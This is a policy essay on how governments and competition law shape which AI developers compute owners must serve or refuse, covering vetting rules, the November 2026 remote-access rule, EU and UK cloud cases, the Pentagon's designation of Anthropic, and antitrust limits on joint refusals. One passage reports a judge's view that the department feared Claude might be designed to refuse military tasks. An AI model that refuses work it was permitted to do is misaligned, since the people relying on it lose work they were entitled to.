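American vetting rules began as a measure against hackers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the idea to AI by telling the department to make cloud companies report foreign customers that trained powerful models. It also told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and owners to report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, a threshold the 100,000 chips in the example would just reach.

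In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The rule would not have covered American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. The 2021 order doesn't depend on Biden's, so the department could still require identity checks, but it doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

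California came closer to adopting vetting rules for domestic customers. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to vet any customer using enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, a 2025 California law, puts transparency duties on large developers but none on the companies that rent chips to them.

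Congress has concentrated on Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips but can rent them abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled chips much as it regulates exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and it will lapse unless the Senate acts before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

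The government has also made vetting a condition of selling chips to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, began to consider applications to sell certain chips there case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. BIS announced the change in the Federal Register in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which requires the recipient to run "rigorous" KYC checks so that banned users can't log in remotely.

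### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS issued a new rule without waiting for the Senate. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and is open for comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip sales by renting from data centres in third countries.

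A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will provide significant compute to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Those chips would need more than ten years to complete the run in the example.

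The rule limits capacity, not accumulated operations, so a company can't avoid it by renting for a short time. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres that work as a single system, but a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in total, without passing the limit at any of them.

Suppliers have to investigate their customers' customers. BIS expects them to keep records of a foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also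 covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company. The company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a middleman.

Data centres that already served such companies have until about February 17, 2027 to get a licence to continue doing so. BIS will decide each application individually, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them.

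The rule may not survive a challenge in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate the practice. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS now claims that its October 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental, which will probably surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

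Europe and China instead regulate the companies that offer AI models or services. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company that offers the model must notify the European Commission, but the owner of the chips has no duty to vet that company. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer AI services to the public and have no compute threshold.

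The vetting rules now in force concern where the customer comes from. None of the measures above requires a compute owner to check whether a domestic frontier developer is working safely.

### Whom a common rule would empower

If the law forbids every owner to supply a developer, the developer can replace almost none of the capacity it is refused, so even a small owner's refusal becomes effective. But the power to refuse then belongs to whoever writes the rule. An owner has less freedom than before if it must turn away a company on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to serve.

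Owners gain power where a vetting rule leaves decisions to their judgement. Suppose a rival developer orders 100,000 chips from an owner that has its own laboratory. The owner could ask for more documents about the rival's investors, query the answers and take three months over a check that needed two weeks. If the rival complained of late delivery, the owner could reply that it was obeying the law, and contracts often excuse delays for that reason. Even a non-cancellable contract would therefore protect the rival less than it would without the rule.

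A regulator could limit this by setting deadlines, requiring written reasons and making the final decision itself. Heim and colleagues treat verification and enforcement as separate jobs, so the owner could collect the facts while the regulator decided how to respond. Egan and Heim would let the government define a high-risk customer. But officials would rely more on the owners' expertise as the questions became more technical, and Egan and Heim warn that the industry could capture the regulator.

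An owner may also refuse customers for fear of a fine. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that a new tenant is a front for a banned company, and the fine would be $1 billion. The expected cost is $10 million. In the shortage described earlier, a tenant with 100,000 chips was worth $219 million a year more to the owner than the next one in the queue, so the owner would accept the risk. A tenant with 1,000 chips was worth only about $2.2 million more, so the owner would turn it away. Banks have responded similarly to money-laundering rules, by closing the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms that were expensive to check.

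The threshold in Egan and Heim's scheme is meant to spare small tenants, and a startup that needs 120 chips would fall below it. But compliance would take a larger share of revenue from smaller owners. A compliance department that costs $10 million a year would take about 0.01% of Azure's revenue but 2% of the revenue of a neocloud that earned $500 million. If some neoclouds stopped renting to frontier developers as a result, those developers would have fewer alternatives to the hyperscalers.

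The November rule favours American owners more directly. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

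Chip designers also gain influence, because they now have a legal reason to ask which tenants an owner serves. Nvidia has told customers that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, which cites CNBC. An owner that depends on Nvidia could therefore lose its next delivery because of the tenants it accepts.

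Heim and colleagues expect vetting to have little effect on competition, because it would cover only the few customers that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a single job. But those customers include the owners' main rivals in AI. Google, for example, would learn what Anthropic planned to train on Google's chips, and when. Owners already have some of this information, but a legal duty to ask for it would make it hard for a developer to refuse to answer.

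A rule that covered only rented capacity would exempt an owner's own laboratory, because the laboratory is not a customer. Anthropic's use of Google's computing capacity would then be subject to checks that Google DeepMind avoided. Heim and colleagues would cover in-house use too. Egan and Heim would consider covering it above the threshold, but they acknowledge that the US government would probably need new legal authority, since the 2021 order is about the customers of cloud companies.

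Extending the same duties to in-house use would not solve the problem by itself, because Google would be checking itself. Biden's order avoided this by requiring developers and the owners of large clusters to report to the government, regardless of who owned the chips. That approach would also cover a developer such as Anthropic when it leases chips directly, with no cloud company to vet it.

### Objections and replies

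Some customers object to vetting because they don't want cloud companies to watch what they do. Egan and Heim reply that the basic scheme needs only chip-hours, which owners already record for billing. This is a good answer for counting chip-hours, but distinguishing training from other work takes more detailed measurements, and Heim and colleagues accept that some could expose details of a customer's data. They hope that "confidential computing", in which chips process data that the owner can't read, will one day let a developer prove facts about its work without revealing the rest. They also note that privacy laws mainly protect individuals, while frontier developers are companies. That answers the legal objection, but a company still has reason to hide its plans from a competitor.

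Sara Hooker, who then led research at the developer Cohere, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer, smaller models often outperform older, larger ones because developers have better data and methods. Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it or letting it compute for longer before it answers, and counting only the compute used in the original training run leaves out both. She thought thresholds fixed in advance were likely to fail, and preferred thresholds that adjusted to current models and included other measures of risk.

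Egan and Heim had accepted part of this before she wrote. They noted that some specialised models trained with little compute already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and they left those models to other safeguards. They also wanted regular reviews of the threshold. Their scheme uses compute only to identify customers that deserve a closer look, which is easier than measuring how dangerous a model is.

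However, lowering the threshold would extend vetting to smaller customers. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, officials would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years to keep catching models with that ability. A customer could reach the new level by renting 1,000 chips for a year, so owners would be vetting some startups as well as frontier developers. If officials left the threshold alone, the leading developers would soon exceed it routinely. OpenAI could have done 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours with all the chips that Epoch AI estimates it was using at the end of 2025. Hooker's criticism is therefore a serious problem for a scheme meant to catch every dangerous model, but less so for one meant only to track the few largest developers.

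The scheme is also limited to training, with inference left for later. This gap is growing because developers can now get better results by using more compute each time a model answers, and a customer could rent chips to run a stolen model without ever training one.

Critics also expect capacity to move to countries with looser rules, as it did under export controls. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Chinese companies rented capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese customers because it could push them towards Chinese suppliers, whereas an American owner can see how much compute a tenant uses and cut off access.

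They propose to address migration through international agreement, backed if necessary by the threat to withhold American chips. The November rule uses that threat without an agreement, since it applies to American-controlled chips wherever they are. The threat works as long as few good alternatives exist. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about a million H100-equivalents, so the 100,000 chips in the example would be about a tenth of their total. A developer could complete the same run on 10,000 chips in about 290 days, but in that time a developer that still had access to 100,000 could train ten such models.

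## Laws and government orders that make owners serve or refuse

Vetting rules require owners to turn away certain customers. Competition law can force an owner to serve a customer it would rather refuse, but it rarely does.

### When a company has to deal with a rival

American companies generally have no duty to deal, which is a legal obligation to serve customers, including rivals, on fair terms. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a private business can choose its customers freely unless it means to create or maintain a monopoly.

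In the best-known exception, the Supreme Court in 1985 upheld a verdict against Aspen Skiing, which owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado. For years the company had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, but it ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. Later courts have looked for the same two signs: a profitable arrangement that the company ended, and a short-term loss that makes sense only as a way to harm a rival.

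In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court said the Aspen case was "at or near the outer boundary" of the law. It worried that companies would invest less if they had to share what they built. A judge who orders a company to deal with a rival also has to set the price and supervise the terms, which courts do badly. Rivals forced to negotiate with each other may also collude.

A developer that sued a compute owner for refusing to supply it would first have to show that the owner had monopoly power. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand thought 90% of a market was enough, 60% was doubtful and 33% was too little. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and no other owner has more. The developer could argue for a narrower market, such as blocks of several hundred megawatts available within three months, where only one or two owners may have anything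 to offer.

It would also have to show that the owner had sacrificed profit. In the glut described earlier, an owner that dropped a developer gave up $183 million a month and gained $3 million, so a judge would have reason to be suspicious. In the shortage, the owner gave up only 5% of the rent and had another tenant waiting. American law is therefore most likely to catch refusals made in a glut, when owners have the least reason to refuse. It also favours existing tenants. A developer that never had a contract can't point to an arrangement that the owner ended, so Anthropic would have had a weak case against Meta for turning it down.

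European law goes further. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, which can include refusing to supply. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that the rival had to share the network only if refusing would eliminate the publisher as a competitor, the publisher had no realistic substitute, and the rival had no good reason to refuse.

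In February 2025 the court relaxed this test for systems that a company has opened to outsiders. Google had kept an app for finding electric-car chargers off Android Auto, its software for car dashboards. The court held that this could be an abuse even if the app could survive without Android Auto. Rented compute is more like Android Auto than like the newspaper's delivery network, so a developer refused by Google's cloud business might not have to prove that it needed Google's chips to survive. A developer refused by Meta, which has mainly kept its chips for itself, probably would.

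Both developers would still have to show that the owner was dominant. European courts usually presume dominance at a market share of 50% and seldom find it below 40%. Amazon has about 30% of the European cloud market and Microsoft 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Their shares of the world's AI compute are smaller. An owner with no spare chips would also have a good reason to refuse.

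### Cloud cases in Britain, the EU and the United States

Britain and the EU have newer laws that let regulators impose duties on large technology companies without first proving an abuse. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of cloud services. The inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the British market and that customers very rarely switched, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026). It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for their conduct.

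The CMA's board chose not to pursue this on March 31, 2026. It accepted voluntary commitments from the two companies on interoperability and on egress fees, which cloud companies charge when data leaves their systems (Kirkwood, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, 2026). By October both companies had taken steps to connect their data centres with rivals', starting with Google's, and to remove data-transfer fees for customers that switched (The Indian Express, *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*). The CMA said they could do more and kept a full investigation under review (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026). It has not designated either company's cloud.

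The CMA has proposed to designate Microsoft's business software instead, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives February 13, 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. Microsoft charges more for some of this software when customers run it on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on Azure. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) says designation would let the CMA act on these prices. Designation might make Azure's customers more willing to leave, but it would not require Microsoft to rent chips to anyone.

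The European Commission began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the Digital Markets Act on November 18, 2025. The act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", its term for companies that other businesses need in order to reach customers. In June 2026 the Commission preliminarily concluded that both clouds should count as gatekeepers, though neither met the act's numerical thresholds. It considered AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*.

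The Commission had not announced a final decision by the end of November, but two people familiar with the case expected it to confirm the designations within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules*. The companies would then have six months to comply. If they failed, they could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*.

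The DMA requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access only for app stores, search engines and social networks. CNA's sources said the two clouds would also have to meet new conditions but did not describe them. AI developers may benefit more from the act's data rule, which bars a gatekeeper from using its business customers' unpublished data to compete with them. The FTC's staff found that at least one cloud company could see its AI partner's weekly revenue. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper probably couldn't use such figures to plan its own models.

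Neither the British nor the European investigation proposes to designate Google's cloud. Both measure power by sales of cloud services, in which Google ranks third, although it owns more AI compute than anyone else. Microsoft has complained that the Commission is ignoring Google's growing power. Microsoft has an obvious interest in making this complaint, but it has some merit in the case of frontier developers.

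The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud providers of every size. A customer has to give at most two months' notice to start switching providers, and the current provider normally has 30 days to complete the switch. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching. They can still charge a penalty if a customer ends a fixed-term contract early, so the act would not free Anthropic from its minimum payments to Amazon or Google. The act also does not require another owner to accept the customer.

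The United States has no comparable law. Under the Biden administration, the FTC began investigating Microsoft's licensing terms, including whether the company ties its office software to its cloud. No resulting lawsuit has been reported. In October 2025 a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that its exclusive supply deal had restricted OpenAI's compute and so raised the price of ChatGPT. To win, they would have to show that Microsoft caused the shortage and was not just short of capacity itself.

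### Regulating clouds like utilities

American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed stronger rules in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compare cloud companies with railways, power grids and other networks that many businesses depend on. They would require cloud companies to serve customers without discrimination and separate the cloud business from AI model development.

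Congress has separated such businesses before. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Without that rule, a railway that owned a coal mine could have kept its wagons for its own coal when wagons were scarce. Similarly, an owner of computing capacity that also runs an AI laboratory can keep the newest chips for its own researchers.

A separation rule would leave an owner with no AI model of its own, like a neocloud, so it would have no reason to give up rental income just to weaken a developer. Google, for example, would have to split Google DeepMind from its cloud business, and the laboratory would then rent chips like any other tenant. A non-discrimination rule would forbid Google to disadvantage rival developers but leave it with a motive to do so, so officials would have to watch how it treated each customer.

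Equal treatment is hard to define when there are too few chips. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips to rent and two developers each need 100,000. If the owner divides the chips in proportion to the orders, each developer gets 50,000. But one of them could order 200,000 and get two-thirds of the chips, so both would soon exaggerate their orders. An auction would give the chips to whoever had the most money, and a queue would favour the developers already in it. Developers would also most need an equal-treatment rule during a shortage, because that is when owners have the most to gain from discriminating, but the rule would then be hardest to apply.

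Owners would also object that they would build less if they had to share capacity on terms that officials set. Amazon, for example, spends heavily on data centres because it expects to choose how to use them. Separating ownership of computing capacity from model development might also waste money, since Google designs its TPUs together with the models that run on them.

Another objection is that utility rules are meant for natural monopolies, where a second network would be wasteful, while at least five large companies and many neoclouds compete to rent out compute. A defender could reply that American and English law have long required innkeepers and road hauliers to serve everyone, even though they had many competitors. But those businesses could usually take another customer, whereas owners of AI chips often have no spare capacity.

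Narechania and Sitaraman also support a public option, in which the government provides computing capacity itself. Several governments already do this on a small scale. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot programme in January 2024, gives American researchers time on public and donated machines. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. At 40% of full speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole machine for about a year and a half, leaving no capacity for other users.

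Public programmes of this size can help the startups and universities that find it hardest to rent from private owners, but they can't replace what a frontier developer would lose. The European Commission announced a larger plan in February 2025, with €20 billion to support "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. One gigafactory could finish the same run within a month, giving a new developer a real alternative. Officials would then have to decide which developers should get the chips, and they might give chips last to a developer that displeased the government.

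### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

In 2026, the US government came close to ordering owners to stop supplying a frontier developer. The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop some of its limits on military use of Claude, but Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X the same day that he would label the company a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it.

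Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, so Hegseth's post, read literally, would have barred them from renting chips to Anthropic. At the time, Anthropic had no contract with SpaceX to fall back on.

The formal designation in March was much narrower. It barred contractors from using Anthropic's technology in their military work, according to Mint's *Microsoft to keep using Anthropic's Claude for many clients*. It did not restrict what contractors sold to Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that contractors may have to identify any direct or indirect use of Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the department tells them to. Whether the ban covers a contractor's ordinary office work depends on the case.

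Microsoft said that its lawyers had studied the designation and that it would keep offering Claude to all its customers except the Department of War. Google and Amazon soon said much the same, according to Republic World's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft Back Anthropic AI for Civilian Use Despite Pentagon Ban*. According to The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*, Amazon also offered to help military customers move to other AI models on its own cloud. Amazon could therefore keep both Anthropic and the military as customers.

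None of the three companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, is reported to have reduced Anthropic's supply of compute, and Anthropic later enlarged its commitments to Google and Microsoft. But they risked little by continuing to supply it, because the designation never required them to stop. Their response therefore doesn't show what they would have done if the government had enforced Hegseth's original post. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and built it an $11 billion data-centre campus, but it also serves more than 11,000 government agencies.

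The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under a defence-procurement law, calling it "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism. The court also issued a permanent injunction.

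On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that a supplier will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling applies to defence work and does not ban Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

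Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. On October 13, it asked the full court to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

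The Washington ruling could also weaken compute owners that want to refuse the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that officials may now be able to use the act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the act would cover a cloud company that threatened to shut off a service because the government hadn't paid. An owner can switch off its chips more easily than Anthropic can retrain a model, so under the court's reasoning the owner might look like the greater risk.

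In the summer of 2026 the government acted on Anthropic more directly, ordering it to block foreign nationals from its most capable models. Officials therefore didn't need Anthropic's suppliers to withhold anything. When the government can reach a developer and the developer is likely to obey, ordering it directly is simpler than instructing half a dozen owners, who might each interpret the order differently. An order to the owners is more useful when a developer ignores officials or works abroad, as with the Chinese companies covered by the November rule on remote access.

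### Whether owners could refuse together

A government order can cut a developer off from every supplier of computing capacity at once, but an owner acting alone usually can't. Owners that thought a developer was reckless might want to agree to refuse it. American antitrust law restricts such agreements much more strictly than refusals by a single company, because competitors acting together can have a monopolist's power even when none of them is a monopolist.

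A concern for safety doesn't make a boycott legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because a group of competitors can't decide for itself that competition is bad for the public. Owners with their own AI laboratories would face particular suspicion, because they would gain customers from the developer they refused.

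The law allows some cooperation. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court said that a joint exclusion is not automatically illegal if the group lacks market power and doesn't control something its competitors need. That would protect a few small neoclouds that jointly refused to serve a frontier developer, but their refusal would hardly slow the developer. The five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, so an agreement among them would be far more effective and far more likely to break the law.

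The table gives a rough guide to how American antitrust law would treat several arrangements. No court has decided a case about withholding compute for safety reasons.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Each owner decides alone to refuse a developer | Usually lawful unless the owner has monopoly power |
| Large owners agree to refuse a particular developer | Probably illegal, even if they fear an accident |
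| Owners write a common safety standard and each decides how to use it | May be lawful if the standard is objective and the process is open |
| Owners jointly ask Congress to require refusals | Lawful |
| Every owner refuses because a federal law requires it | Lawful |
| Owners follow a plan the government approved under the Defense Production Act | Protected while they keep to the plan |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the government used it to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries of protective equipment. A plan to withhold chips from a dangerous developer might qualify, but only if the government wanted it.

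Most proposals for a coordinated slowdown concern developers. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers also pause some of their work. They consider a voluntary version, a formal agreement, a shared auditor and a legal requirement, and say antitrust law is an obstacle to some of these.

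The 2026 calls to pace AI development had a similar focus. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. None of these steps relies on the owners of computing capacity withholding chips. He has also called for regulating every American frontier developer, according to CNA, while the Trump administration has preferred pro-growth policies.

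A pact among developers would bind owners that have their own frontier laboratories, such as Google and Meta, but not neoclouds. A neocloud could still rent tens of thousands of chips to a developer that broke the pact or never joined it, and the other developers would then have little reason to keep waiting. Owners could therefore help enforce the pact by refusing to rent to such developers, but without government approval, an agreement among owners to do so would face the same antitrust problem.

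### Reconciling the two duties

A duty to serve would protect developers from owners that compete with them, but it could also force an owner to supply a developer it thought was dangerous. American transport law has handled this conflict in two ways.

US railways have to carry dangerous goods. In 2009 the federal rail regulator told Union Pacific that it had to quote rates for chlorine shipments it would have preferred to refuse. A chlorine leak in a city could kill many people, but the regulator left that danger to government safety rules. Airlines also have to serve the public, but federal law lets them refuse a passenger or cargo that they think might endanger safety.

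If compute owners followed the railway rule, they would have to serve any developer that met the official safety standard. Google could not use safety as an excuse to hold back Anthropic, but a careful owner could not refuse a developer over a danger that the standard had missed. Under the airline rule, the careful owner could refuse, but so could an owner that only wanted to hurt a rival. How well either rule worked would depend on whether officials or owners were better at recognising a dangerous developer. Owners see more of what happens on their machines, but they have a financial interest in which developers are served.

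The owner could instead report its concerns and let a regulator decide while the developer kept using the chips. A rival then couldn't cause a delay just by objecting. But if the regulator took two weeks, a developer with 100,000 chips could complete about half of a 10²⁶-operation training run before anyone told it to stop.
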